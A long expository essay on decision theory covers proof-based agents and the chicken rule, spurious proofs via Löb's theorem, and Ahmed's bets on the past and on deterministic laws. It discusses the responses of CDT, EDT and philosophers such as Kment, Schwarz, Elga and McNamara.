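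Soares and Fallenstein claim that PA cannot refute any of the options open to this agent. Reversing the order of the actions shows that this is slightly too strong. The agent then first checks whether taking the ten yields 10. T proves that it does, and T can also verify that this is the agent's first check, so T proves "A()=2" and therefore "A()≠1". The refutation does no harm here, because the agent has already returned 2. Unlike the chicken rule, best-first search sometimes lets T prove what the agent will do.

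The two methods are still closely related, because the agent first looks for a proof that some action yields the best outcome, and such a proof exists for any refuted action. Benson-Tilsen shows that no other search order guarantees the best result for an agent that knows only the available actions and the possible outcomes. If the list for some action began with a lower outcome, another action might dominate it, and the agent would then reject it whatever its outcome. The agent also needs no separate chicken rule in the version of the theory that uses provability logic.

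Simplifying the agent further can make it fail. Someone on LessWrong proposed that the agent should use a stronger oracle to survey all theorems of the form "A()=a → U()≥u" and take the action with the highest u, or report an error if there is no highest u. This would remove both the chicken rule and the need for a finite set of actions. But suppose T proves that the agent reports an error. Then T proves A()≠a for every action a, so it also proves "A()=a → U()≥u" for every a and every u. There is then no highest u, and the agent reports an error. This argument can be formalized in T, so by Löb's theorem T proves that the agent reports an error. If T is sound, the agent does report an error.

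### What the chicken rule costs

Benson-Tilsen finds the chicken rule unsatisfactory because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The result about search orders weakly suggests that agents that know all the logical consequences of their beliefs cannot avoid some self-inflicted ignorance of this kind. Benson-Tilsen sees this as a reason to study reasoners that do not know all those consequences.

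*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* raises the problem of evidence from outside the code. Its example is an agent that pictures a number just before choosing it and at no other time, so a brain scan can reveal that it is about to choose the five. If the agent could use the scan in its proofs, the chicken rule would make it choose the ten instead, and the scan would be wrong. An agent with this rule therefore cannot reason from evidence that reliably reveals its choice before it acts.

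In March 2013, LessWrong users discussed a problem with agents that are almost copies of each other. They were considering the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the problem also arises in Newcomb's program. Let A'() be the same as A(), except that it checks action 2 before action 1 in step 1, and let the predictor run A'() instead of A(). If T is sound, the chicken rule never applies, so one would expect the difference not to matter.

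But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T cannot prove its own consistency, so adding the assumption "T is inconsistent" to T produces no contradiction. Under this assumption every statement has a proof, so the chicken rule applies to the first action that each program checks. A() then returns 1 and A'() returns 2, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty, the agent takes only that box, and U() returns 0. T therefore cannot prove "A()=1 → U()=1,000,000", because the added assumption would then imply that U() returns both 0 and 1,000,000. This is the theorem that made the agent take one box, and it is no longer provable because of a difference in the chicken rule, even though neither program ever uses that rule.

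One reply was to let both programs go through the theorems of T and act on the first refutation they find. This works if T can prove that both programs' first refutations concern the same action. Otherwise the problem returns. The objector answered that no redesign can avoid the problem altogether, because T cannot exclude the case in which every statement has a proof, and so what the agent can prove will always depend on that case.

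The program that always returns Low poses a different difficulty. Soares and Fallenstein note that best-first search selects the best provable option when the agent applies it to itself, but may still name Med as the best option for this program. The protection works because the agent takes an action if it has proved it won't take it. When the agent evaluates some other program, it cannot make that program act contrary to the proof. So the repairs prevent one kind of agent from acting on worthless conditionals about itself, but they don't explain what makes a conditional worthless.

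People seem to manage without such an explanation. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows that she will take the ten and wonders what would happen if she took the five. She may think of something absurd, such as that she would have to be blind, but she still takes the ten. The formal agent can instead take the five, and its absurd beliefs about the ten then keep it from noticing the mistake. Demski and Garrabrant also suggest that the right counterfactuals look so easy to an outside observer because whoever sets up the problem has already divided the world into an agent and a gap where the agent goes.

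### Why a little randomness is not enough

Readers have repeatedly proposed giving the agent a small chance of acting at random. No action would then have probability zero, so one could calculate the utility conditional on each. This works with the two bills, because taking the ten is worth 10 even when it happens by accident.

Newcomb's problem is harder because U() calls the agent twice. Slepnev's objection is that the random errors in the two calls would have to be correlated. A short calculation shows why. Suppose each call returns the wrong action with probability ε, independently of the other call. For an agent that normally takes one box, the expected utilities conditional on the choice are

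- one box: (1 − ε) × 1,000,000
- both boxes: (1 − ε) × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

For an agent that normally takes both boxes, ε replaces 1 − ε. In either case, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, as in CDT, because an accidental choice is no evidence about the prediction.

If instead the same error always affects both calls, taking one box is worth 1,000,000 and taking both is worth 1,000, so the agent takes one box. But arranging the errors this way tells the agent where its copies are, which it was supposed to find out through proofs. A critic objected that every physical agent makes slight, uncorrelated errors, so a theory that can't handle them has a serious problem. Slepnev answered that the proof-based agent can handle a world with chance, and that he denied only that independent errors would remove the spurious proofs.

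Uncertainty about the situation does not help much either. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the two bills can still have the usual problem within that 95%. They think exploration helps more, where the agent sometimes tries each action and learns what happens. This works only if the agent cannot predict when it is about to explore. One way to prevent such predictions is to have the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do, which is close to the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen warns that the probabilistic version of the rule may be weaker than the original. In one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, an agent that takes any action of probability zero may raise that probability only to an infinitesimal.

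An agent that explores can also learn the wrong lesson when others predict its behavior. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer may be unable to foresee a theft that the agent commits only as a rare random experiment, or may see no point in punishing it. The agent would then learn that stealing is profitable, although it would not get the job if it routinely stole.

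## Betting on what the past caused you to do

In his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, gives a case that, unlike Newcomb's problem, needs no highly accurate predictor. Bob has written a proposition P on a slip of paper, and Alice has to take one of two bets on it. Bet 1 risks one dollar to win ten, and Bet 2 risks ten dollars to win one. Alice wins if P is true and loses if P is false. Before she chooses, Bob tells her that P is the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 now.

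| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Take Bet 1 | 10 | −1 |
| Take Bet 2 | 1 | −10 |

In each column, Bet 1 pays 9 more than Bet 2. Alice has no influence on the past, so CDT holds her probability p for P fixed while comparing the bets:

- Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
- Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10.

Bet 1 is better whatever p is. But suppose the past causes everything Alice does. If she takes Bet 1, the past did not cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses a dollar. If she takes Bet 2, the past caused her to, so P is true and she wins a dollar. She can never win or lose ten dollars, so EDT values Bet 1 at −1 and Bet 2 at 1.

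The table has the same structure as Nozick's. Each payoff is −10, plus 11 if P is true, plus 9 if Alice takes Bet 1. In Newcomb's problem, the payoff is 1,000,000 if the predictor expected one-boxing, plus 1,000 if the agent takes both boxes. In both cases, the agent can collect the smaller amount only by an act that shows the larger one is missing.

Ahmed requires Alice to be highly confident in determinism, but not certain of it, as Kment notes in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. Bet 1 always loses a dollar, because the past cannot have caused Alice to take Bet 2 if she doesn't take it. Let d be the probability, given that she takes Bet 2, that the past caused her to. The expected value of Bet 2 is d − 10(1 − d) = 11d − 10, so EDT prefers it to Bet 1 if d is above 9/11, or about 82%.

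### The bet as a program

Ahmed states the case in words. The program below and the proofs about it adapt the case to Slepnev's framework and are not taken from any published source.

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 10 if P else -1
    else:
        return 1 if P else -10
```

A() returns 1 to take Bet 1 and 2 to take Bet 2. P stands for a calculation on the past state of the world, which comes out true if that state causes the agent to take Bet 2. T needs one premise about P:

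P ↔ A()=2.

Suppose A()=1. Then "A()=2" is false, so by the premise P is false, and U() returns −1. Hence T proves

A()=1 → U()=−1.

Now suppose A()=2. By the premise P is true, and U() returns 1. Hence T proves

A()=2 → U()=1.

If T is sound, the chicken rule ensures that T proves no other utility for either bet. The agent takes Bet 2 and wins a dollar.

T also proves that U() returns either 1 or −1, so the 10 and the −10 in Ahmed's table don't affect the choice, just as the 1,001,000 didn't in Newcomb's problem. Assuming P already implies that the agent takes Bet 2, so the column-by-column argument for Bet 1 fails in T for the same reason as the one for two-boxing.

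### What the agent has to know about the past

The premise has two halves. "P → A()=2" means that if the past caused the agent to take Bet 2, then the agent takes Bet 2, which is part of what "cause" means. "A()=2 → P" means that the agent takes Bet 2 only if the past caused it to, which requires determinism.

Suppose T contained the half about causes but not the half about determinism, and nothing else about P. It would still prove that Bet 1 loses a dollar, but not whether Bet 2 wins one or loses ten. Slepnev's agent, which needs a theorem about every action, would give up. The agent that Soares and Fallenstein describe would look for a proof that some bet pays 10, then for a proof that one pays 1, find neither, and accept the certain loss of Bet 1 on reaching −1.

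The derivation does not require T to specify the past state, not even the position of a single particle or a date. Leaving it out also helps, because an axiom specifying where the past was leading would ruin the agent's reasoning.

Suppose we add the axiom that the past causes the agent to take Bet 2. From this axiom and the premise, T proves "A()=2" and therefore "A()≠1". The chicken rule, which checks for a refutation of Bet 1 before one of Bet 2, then makes the agent take Bet 1. The agent loses a dollar, and the axiom is false. If the axiom is instead that the past causes the agent to take Bet 1, T proves "A()≠2", so the agent takes Bet 2 and wins a dollar. This axiom is also false. Oddly, the agent does better when the added axiom implies that it will lose.

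Yet the world did have some past state, which caused the agent to take one of the two bets. T can contain a complete and true description of that state, including the agent's code and its proof oracle. Adding a true axiom to a sound system keeps it sound. But as with the two bills, T still can't derive the agent's action from the description, because it would have to prove its own consistency.

In this problem one can say exactly what T is missing. The agent takes Bet 1 only if the chicken rule makes it, since otherwise it compares −1 with 1 and takes Bet 2. T can prove this from the code, so it proves

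A()=1 ↔ □(A()≠1).

"The agent does not take Bet 1" is therefore equivalent, in T, to "T does not prove that the agent does not take Bet 1". Gödel built this kind of sentence to prove his incompleteness theorems. If T is consistent, the sentence is true but T cannot prove it. The sentence is also equivalent, in T, to T's consistency. Adding the axiom that the past causes Bet 2 thus amounts to adding the axiom that T, with this axiom included, is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, T is then inconsistent.

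A related difficulty arises without any oracle. *Decision-making under determinism*, a blog post about Ahmed's cases, traces it to the fact that things outside a person's causal control can have logical consequences within it. Nobody controls the distant past or the laws of nature, but in a deterministic world the two together determine whether a person raises her arm. She cannot hold both fixed while asking what would happen under each of her options.

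The post gives a sharper version of this case that is a problem for every theory. Suppose you have strong evidence that certain deterministic laws hold, and that under those laws the early universe leads to your lowering your arm. Lowering your arm signals that you accept both claims, and raising it signals that you reject their conjunction. You want your signal to be true, so it seems obvious that you should lower your arm. But suppose you raise it. Then the two claims cannot both be true, so your signal must be correct. Lowering your arm carries no such guarantee. This holds whether "suppose" is read as CDT or as EDT would read it. The post tentatively concludes that one should not evaluate options by looking at possible situations in which someone takes them.

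The proof-based agent avoids the problem in Betting on the Past because T does not settle which past is actual. This works as long as the agent gets no evidence about what its past will cause it to do, such as the brain scan that the chicken rule prevents it from using.

### How far back the choice reaches

When someone asked on LessWrong what these theories would recommend in Ahmed's case, one commenter replied that UDT takes Bet 2. The questioner was less sure. Alice's decision algorithm already existed yesterday, so perhaps its output could influence what yesterday's world was like. But Bob could write his proposition about a much earlier time, perhaps the birth of the universe, when nothing was running her algorithm. If the date were early enough, the logical influence would seem to disappear and the agent would switch to Bet 1, while EDT would recommend Bet 2 however early the date.

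The worry deserves to be taken seriously, since a prominent advocate of theories in this family has argued that a decision procedure can control only what happens after its earliest instance.

A commenter answered that Alice is not trying to influence the past state. P is about what that state leads to, which is her own future action. Similarly, a program cannot influence its code, but it does determine what the code computes, and a computer emulation of a human brain makes decisions without altering the brain scan it started from. On this view, it doesn't matter how old the past state is.

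The commenter also objected to saying that Alice "changes" yesterday's world. Changing something means making it different from before, but there is no earlier version of yesterday in which P was false. There are only the worlds that go with each of her possible decisions. If she takes Bet 2, P was always true in yesterday's world, and only people's knowledge of P changes.

The derivation supports this answer, since T uses the premise "P ↔ A()=2", which contains no date. A bet about the Big Bang therefore yields the same two theorems as a bet about yesterday. But the theory doesn't explain why T should contain this premise. Someone who thinks an agent shouldn't treat facts about the early universe as dependent on its output can accept that the premise is true but reject it as a basis for choice.

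The same commenter wondered what CDT is supposed to do here. If Alice causes her own action, and P is about her action, she seems to have a causal influence on whether P is true. The questioner replied with a variant in which somebody predicted Alice's choice perfectly a hundred years ago and left a note recording what state the world was in. Bob settles the bet by reading the note, not by watching Alice. The questioner thought it clear that CDT now takes Bet 1, as it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

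Written as a program, the variant is indeed Newcomb's problem with other numbers:

```
def U():
    note = A()
    P = (note == 2)
    if A() == 1:
        return 10 if P else -1
    else:
        return 1 if P else -10
```

T no longer needs determinism as a separate premise, because it can prove "P ↔ A()=2" from the code. The agent takes Bet 2 again.

This led the questioner to ask whether the agent still differed from EDT, and whether the probability of o given a must be 1 when "if a, then o" is true. A proof of the conditional is enough to make that probability 1, but its truth alone is not, for the same reason that the agent looks for proofs. Anyone who assigns probability 1 to T's theorems and a positive probability to taking Bet 2 must also assign probability 1 to winning a dollar conditional on taking it. So EDT and the proof-based agent must agree about Ahmed's bet. The questioner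 knew of no precisely specified problem on which they disagree, apart from those where it matters whether the agent updates on what it has observed.

As a possible test, the questioner described an agent that always takes a red box, unless cosmic rays are on their way, in which case another program replaces the agent's decision algorithm with one that takes a green box. A proof-based agent's choice of colour does not determine whether there are cosmic rays. The world program contains two agents, A() and the replacement, and the rays determine which of them runs. A() returning "green" would not imply that there were rays, so T has no premise like "P ↔ A()=2". EDT might disagree, since an agent that does not know which of the two algorithms it is running can take a green choice as a sign of cosmic rays.

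### Choosing between pasts

Ahmed takes the bet to show that an agent in a deterministic world should think of herself as choosing between roads that were separate all along. On this view, the common picture of a decision as a fork in a road, with one past and several futures, is misleading. The worlds she can bring about differ in their pasts as well as their futures. Usually the past differences are microscopic and matter to nobody, but Bob's bet makes them matter to Alice.

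The agent's two theorems fit this picture well. One describes a world in which P was false all along and the agent loses a dollar, and the other describes a world in which P was true all along and the agent wins a dollar. But both of Ahmed's roads are possible worlds, which obey the same laws and start from slightly different states. Only one of the agent's two worlds is consistent, as in Newcomb's problem.

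Philosophers who do not share Ahmed's sympathy for EDT have reached a similar view of the past by thinking about counterfactuals. Dorr's *Against Counterfactual Miracles* starts from a puzzle. If you had blinked once more a moment ago, it seems clear that the distant past would have been the same and that the laws of nature would still have been true. But in a deterministic world, the distant past and the laws together imply that you did not blink once more, so one of these two judgments must be wrong.

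David Lewis held the past fixed and let a small "miracle", a local violation of the actual laws, bring about the extra blink. Dorr instead holds the laws fixed and lets the past differ, but only in microscopic detail, according to McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*. Its large-scale history still matches that of the actual past.

A causal theorist who defines CDT by counterfactuals can adopt Dorr's account of them. On that account, if Alice had taken Bet 1, the past would have caused her to take it, and she would have lost a dollar, so CDT recommends Bet 2. Dorr's is the version of CDT closest to proof-based decision theory in this case, because both hold the laws fixed and let the past vary with the supposed action. Kment shows that Dorr's version gives the wrong answer in a companion case where the bet concerns the laws.

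Ahmed objects that a theory which counts this kind of dependence is no longer causal. Schwarz, who is sympathetic to CDT, partly agrees in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*. If Alice takes Bet 2, the past is as she hoped, but not *because* she took Bet 2, so nobody could praise her for bringing it about. Nothing good results from her act, and the act itself costs her the extra 9. Schwarz asks why we should then think the act is any good.

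### What Bob wrote on the slip

Schwarz also doubts that Ahmed's case shows what it seems to show, because the verdict depends on the exact wording of P. (Schwarz discusses raising or lowering a hand; what follows puts the same argument in terms of the two bets.)

Bob says that the past was such as to cause Alice to take Bet 2. This arguably means only that she takes Bet 2 and does not do so by chance. If she had taken Bet 1, the past would surely not have been such as to cause her to take Bet 2. She can therefore make Bob's claim false by taking Bet 1, so it isn't outside her control, and CDT agrees that she should take Bet 2. The LessWrong commenter had this doubt about what CDT is supposed to do.

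Ahmed gives a more precise wording in a 2014 article: the laws of the actual world, together with the state of the world 10,000 years ago, entail that she takes Bet 2. Schwarz thinks the phrase "the actual world" causes trouble, and shows this with a stranger pair of bets. The first is a bet that everything is as it actually is, which pays $1 if that is true and costs $10 if it is false. The second is a bet against the same proposition, which pays $10 if the proposition is false and costs $1 if it is true. The proposition sounds like a truism, so you expect to bet on it. But if you had bet against it, something would have been different from how it actually is, and you would have won $10, so CDT seems to advise against betting on the truism.

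This is because the sentence has two readings. When you use it to describe whatever world you are in, it cannot be false. In a question about what would have happened, it describes this world in every detail, so the slightest difference would make it false. People naturally interpret the bet using the first reading and then evaluate the counterfactual using the second.

Schwarz finds the same shift in Ahmed's wording about the laws of the actual world. In the harmless sense, that wording again means little more than that Alice takes Bet 2 and not by chance. Kment uses similar words in his version of the bet but stipulates that "the actual world" always refers to the world that is in fact actual. This removes the ambiguity, but it selects the reading that Schwarz thinks people do not naturally have in mind.

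In his book, Ahmed avoids both problems by specifying a particular system of laws, S. P becomes the claim that the state of the world 10,000 years ago, together with S, entails that Alice takes Bet 2, so P is purely about the remote past. Schwarz would prefer to list the past states in question, so that P would not mention Alice's action.

Bob also needs a way to find out who has won. Ahmed suggests that Bob could watch which bet Alice takes and infer whether P is true. But then the payoff depends only on what she does, not on the remote past, so she should clearly take Bet 2. Ahmed recognises this problem and suggests a version without Bob, in which the agent cares about the past for its own sake. Using the numbers from the original table, she values P at 11 and the act of taking Bet 1 at 9, so nobody has to determine who won.

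Schwarz thinks that only this last version challenges CDT, and Schwarz's intuition about it goes against Ahmed's. The state of the world 10,000 years ago is in effect a prediction of what the agent will do. She would be glad to learn that it was one prediction rather than the other, but she can't control that, only whether she gets the 9. "The case really looks like Newcomb's Problem to me," Schwarz writes, and a two-boxer should treat it that way. Schwarz doesn't hold this intuition firmly, and is tempted to say that there is no fact of the matter about what to do here. CDT requires the agent to suppose that she acts differently, and supposing this may be undefined for propositions like these.

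The proof-based agent treats all of these versions alike, whether Bob watches the agent, reads a century-old note, or consults the state of the world 10,000 years ago. As long as T contains enough about the laws to prove "P ↔ A()=2", the same two theorems follow, and the agent takes Bet 2. It does so whether the action causes P to be true or the past state described in P causes the action. Schwarz thinks the direction of causation matters a great deal. A defender of the agent has to explain why it does not, and the derivation doesn't provide an explanation because it never uses the direction.

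I think Schwarz is right that much of the immediate appeal of Bet 2 comes from versions in which Alice's act plainly settles the bet. -->

### Holding fixed what the agent cannot affect

Kment accepts Ahmed's verdict but keeps the causal theorist's concern for what an agent can affect. Kment argues that taking Bet 1 is much like betting that you are not taking that very bet, which is self-undermining.

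Kment's diagnosis starts from Alice's certainty that, given the laws, P is true if she takes Bet 2 and false if she takes Bet 1. Her decision does not affect this connection. According to a principle Kment calls Fixity, an agent who is certain of a fact that her decision does not affect should remain certain of it when she supposes that she takes any of her options. CDT violates this principle. It calculates the value of Bet 1 as 11p − 1 by giving probability p to a situation in which Alice takes Bet 1 and P is true, although she is certain that the laws exclude it. If she keeps the connection fixed, Bet 1 is worth −1 and Bet 2 is worth 1.

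The connection restates the premise "P ↔ A()=2", and the two values are the utilities in T's theorems. So Kment reaches the agent's conclusion by nearly the same steps, but has a reason, which the proof search does not provide, for relying on the premise.

Fixity covers only what the agent is certain of, and Alice doesn't know which past she has. Kment therefore adds that she should evaluate each option assuming that it is compatible with all the facts her decision does not affect. To value Bet 1, she discards the pasts she considers possible that rule out Bet 1 and averages over the rest. In a deterministic world, the only pasts left are those that lead to Bet 1, and in all of them she loses a dollar. If the world is not deterministic and every past leaves both options open, she discards nothing, and the calculation is the same as in CDT.

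For an agent who is unsure which sort of world she is in, the value of an action a is a weighted average. Let D be the claim that the unaffected facts settle whether she does a, and let ◇a be the claim that they are compatible with a:

value of a = P(D | ◇a) × (EDT's value of a, given D) + P(not D | ◇a) × (CDT's value of a, given not D).

This implies that, in Newcomb's problem, an agent should take one box if she is certain that the past and the laws determine her choice, even if the predictor is very reliable but not infallible, and both boxes if she is certain that they leave her choice open. Kment accepts that this requires restricting the dominance argument for two-boxing. Slepnev's agent program is deterministic, so on this account it should take one box, whether or not people should.

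Kment uses a bet with equal stakes to test a rule that Ahmed relies on elsewhere. Under this rule, an agent who can bet at the same stakes on either of two propositions she cannot affect should bet on the more likely one. Suppose Alice's options are now to bet on P or against P, where P is the claim that the past and the laws make her bet against P. She thinks P is probably true, so by the rule she should bet on it. But if she bets on P, then P is false and she loses. If she bets against P, then P is true and she loses again. A proof-based agent would find the same loss for both actions and have no reason to prefer either. Kment's revised rule compares how likely each proposition is on the assumption that the agent can make the corresponding bet, and here both probabilities are zero.

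McNamara describes an even simpler bet. Accepting it wins you a dollar if the past and the laws determine that you accept, and loses you a dollar if they do not. Given determinism, accepting is "like accepting free money". T proves that accepting yields 1 and declining yields 0, so the agent accepts.

The column-by-column argument favors neither option here, since accepting is better if the proposition is true and declining is better if it is false. If CDT holds the past fixed and p is the probability that the past leads to acceptance, accepting is worth 2p − 1. CDT's advice then depends on what the agent expects to do. Under CDT, someone who thinks she will probably decline should decline, and she misses a dollar she would certainly have won by accepting.

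McNamara's remedy relies on the fact that a counterfactual can be true in one conversation and false in another. Suppose Fred was standing at the edge of a roof with no net below. One person says that if he had jumped, he would have died. Another replies that Fred is not suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net, so he would have lived. Both seem right, because the reply directs attention to what would have led up to the jump. McNamara argues that causal decision theorists have paid too little attention to such shifts, and develops a version of CDT that accounts for them and recommends the intuitively right bets in Ahmed's cases.

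McNamara still thinks taking both boxes is right in Newcomb's problem, and so must distinguish that problem from Ahmed's bet. The century-old note makes it hard to find a distinction that a proof-based agent could use, because the program with the note differs from Newcomb's only in its payoffs. For Kment, what matters is whether unaffected facts determine the act, and the note does not change whether they do. A theorist who takes both boxes and also takes Bet 2 has to explain why a written prediction should count as fixed if the past state it could have been derived from does not.

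Some philosophers reply that Alice faces no genuine decision, because she cannot regard herself as free while certain that the past determines her actions. McNamara disagrees and assumes that she can. The proof-based agent can deliberate without taking a side. Its output is as fixed as the result of any other calculation, but it still has to search for proofs to produce that output.

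## Betting on laws of nature and on facts the action does not settle

In Ahmed's bet on the past, the agent had a premise, "P ↔ A()=2", that linked the proposition to its own action. Most bets come without such a premise. Whether a theory of physics is true doesn't depend on how anyone bets on it, and neither do the digits of π. Let D be a proposition of this kind. Action 1 is a bet on D, action 2 is a bet against it, and a correct bet pays 1:

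```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 1 if D else 0
    else:
        return 0 if D else 1
```

The program and the proofs about it apply the existing agents to such bets and do not come from a published source.

### When T settles the fact, and when it does not

Suppose T proves D. Then T also proves "A()=1 → U()=1" and "A()=2 → U()=0", so the agent bets on D. If T refutes D, the two utilities are swapped and the agent bets against D. If T is sound, the agent wins in both cases. The agent needs no special rule for facts it cannot affect. Supposing an action adds a statement to T and removes none, so D stays proved or refuted whichever action the agent considers.

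Nobody knows whether the 10^100th decimal digit of π is even, but a program could calculate the digit, and PA can prove the result of any calculation that ends. An agent with a proof oracle therefore bets correctly. An agent with a limit on proof length does so only if the limit is long enough for the proof, and for this digit any practical limit is far too short. Unless that agent finds a spurious proof, it returns its default. A person would give each answer a probability of about one half. If a correct bet on "even" paid 1000 instead of 1, she would bet on "even" without calculating the digit, while the agent would still return its default.

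Suppose T proves neither D nor its negation. The simplest case is a claim about physics on which T has no axioms. T then proves that betting on D yields either 0 or 1, but not which. To prove "A()=1 → U()=1", T would have to derive D from the agent's action. Without any information about D, it could do this only by refuting "A()=1", which a sound T does not do here. So T proves no conditional that assigns a definite utility to an action. Slepnev's agent gives up. The best-first agent of Soares and Fallenstein finds no proof and runs its last line, "return 1", which bets on D. It would have bet against D if action 1 had been the bet against D.

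A sound T also neither proves nor refutes its own consistency, but this fact is linked to the agent's action, because an inconsistent T proves everything, including the first statement the agent checks. Let D be "T is consistent", and let the best-first agent check action 1 before action 2 at each utility.

1. If T is inconsistent, the first check succeeds and the agent returns 1. T can prove this from the code.
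2. So T proves "A()=2 → D", and therefore "A()=2 → U()=0".
3. T does not prove "A()=1 → U()=1". Together with line 2, that would prove D.
4. T proves neither "A()=2 → U()=1" nor "A()=1 → U()=0". The agent would act on either proof and get a different utility from the one proved, because D is true.
5. The only conditional left is "A()=2 → U()=0". The agent acts on it and bets against the consistency of T.

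The agent loses, as it proved it would. If it checked action 2 first, T would prove "A()=1 → U()=1" in the same way, and the agent would bet on consistency and win. The order of the checks determines the bet, even though it does not affect whether T is consistent. The agent acted on a conditional about one action and had no conditional about the other to compare it with.

### Ahmed's bet on the laws

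Ahmed published a bet of this form in 2013 as a counterexample to CDT. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, states it with the payoffs used above. D is now the proposition that certain deterministic regularities, such as those of Newtonian mechanics, are exceptionless laws of nature. Your evidence favours D, so you give it a probability above one half. You can endorse D by raising your hand or deny it by keeping your hand down, and you care only about being right. You are certain that your choice does not causally influence D or the distant past. Before you adopt any decision theory, it seems obvious that you should endorse D.

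CDT has trouble with this because it depends on what would happen if you acted differently, and on Lewis's account, acting differently would take a small miracle. Suppose D is true. If you raise your hand to endorse it, you win, but if you had kept your hand down, a miracle would have made D false and you would have won by denying it. If you keep your hand down, you lose, but you would also have lost by raising it, because D would then have been false. So if D is true, the choice seems to make no difference. If D is false, however unlikely that is, denying it wins.

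Williamson and Sandgren (2021) argue in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* that whenever endorsing D would win, denying it would win too, so CDT always permits you to deny D. McNamara adds that CDT *requires* you to deny D if you have any credence that D would be false whatever you did.

Dorr's account avoids the problem for this bet by letting the past vary instead. But Williamson and Sandgren construct a matching bet about history. A scientist convinced of determinism is almost certain that the universe was once in a particular state, and she must endorse or deny this in print. If the past would have been different had she acted differently, then by the same argument she is permitted to deny it.

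If a proof-based agent's theory T includes the laws of nature, D, as an axiom, then T proves D and the agent endorses it. If T also includes the past state, the agent endorses that too. The agent can hold both the laws and the past fixed because T cannot prove which action they rule out. Neither Lewis's account nor Dorr's allows this. If D is false but still an axiom of T, the agent endorses it anyway and loses the bet.

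If the laws are not among the axioms and T has no other information about them, the agent has no reasoned answer. Elga's case supplies evidence and a probability, but T cannot take either into account, so the agent treats a 51% chance of D the same as a 99% chance.

### Replies on behalf of CDT

Elga shows that the difficulty extends well beyond Lewis's counterfactuals. In a second case, "Newcomb on the past", H is the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that you raise your hand. You value H at m and keeping your hand down at t. Since you cannot influence H, the argument for taking both boxes tells you to keep your hand down, however large m is and however small t is. Write P₁ for your probabilities on the supposition that you raise your hand, and P₂ for those on the supposition that you do not. If a theory values each act by its expected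 utility on such a supposition, and gives the causal theorist's answer in both cases, then

P₁(D) > P₂(not D) ≥ P₂(H) ≥ P₁(H) ≥ P₁(D).

The first step is that endorsing D is better in the first case. The second holds because D and H together entail that your hand is raised, so if your hand is down and H is true, D must be false. The third follows from keeping your hand down for every positive m and t. The last holds because, if D is true and your hand is up, the state in 1900 must have led to your hand being up. Together, the steps imply that a number is greater than itself, which is impossible, so no such theory exists.

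Elga lists possible responses but endorses none. One could say that the laws do depend on what people do, or accept one-boxing in the second case on the grounds that wanting the world to have been in a particular state in 1900 is so eccentric. One could also stop evaluating acts by supposition, although the known theories that do this have problems of their own. A proof-based agent with D as an axiom gives up two-boxing. T proves "H ↔ A()=1", where action 1 is raising the hand, so the agent raises its hand in both cases if m is greater than t.

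Williamson and Sandgren want CDT to keep the laws fixed, and offer two ways to do it. The first adds impossible worlds to the theory of counterfactuals. In the nearest world where you act differently, the laws and the past are the same as in the actual world, and the only impossibility is that you do not do what they determine. The second interprets the bet as being about whether the *actual* world obeys D. If you had acted differently, a miracle would have occurred, but it would still be true that this world obeys D. Either way, endorsing D wins if and only if D is true. A drawback of the second approach is that if someone insists the bet is about whichever world would result from your act, Williamson and Sandgren have to deny that this is a genuine decision.

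They also consider what happens if a physicist tells you that D, if true, determines that you will not endorse it. Endorsing D is then absurd, but CDT with fixed laws still recommends it. They add a rule that disregards outcomes you know to violate the laws, which makes endorsing D worth 0 and denying it worth your probability that D is false. The best-first agent does badly here. If T contains "D → A()=2" and nothing else about D, the agent proves that endorsing D yields 0 but proves no definite utility for denying it, so it endorses D.

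Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, bases counterfactuals on causal influence instead of similarity between worlds. An equation specifies how your winnings depend on your bet and on whether a miracle occurs. To find what another bet would have paid, you change the bet and hold fixed everything it doesn't influence. In one example, you are certain that no miracle ever occurs. Bet *a* pays $10 if none occurs and nothing otherwise; bet *b* pays $1 if none occurs and $11 otherwise. On Lewis's account, if you took *a*, you would have won $11 by taking *b*. In Gallow's model you would have won $1, so CDT recommends *a*. The same method holds the initial state of the universe fixed, so both the laws and the initial state would have been the same had you chosen differently. Together they entail that you made your actual choice, but Gallow must deny that you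 would still have made it. This means rejecting the principle, accepted by most accounts of counterfactuals, that whatever follows logically from what would have been true would also have been true. The proof-based agent accepts everything T derives from a supposed action, and avoids the contradiction only because T cannot derive it.

McNamara lets the context determine what stays fixed, and describes an example of Dorr's in which Lewis's account sounds wrong. Frank has spent his career defending a true deterministic law. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on his lectern, his career would have been a mistake. In a debate about whether the law holds, nobody would accept that. McNamara explains that the debate raises a question, and the answer must be the same in the nearest world where things go differently as it is in the actual world. Ahmed's bet raises the question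 whether D is true, and your choice does not causally influence the answer. Endorsing D is therefore worth your probability for D, and denying it is worth one minus that probability. This depends on identifying the right question. In the bet on the past, McNamara finds two competing questions whose answers cannot both stay fixed, and drops both constraints, so this version of CDT agrees with EDT there. Elga had briefly suggested that what one supposes might vary with the decision, but saw no obvious way to extend this to choices that combine a bet on the laws with a bet on the past.

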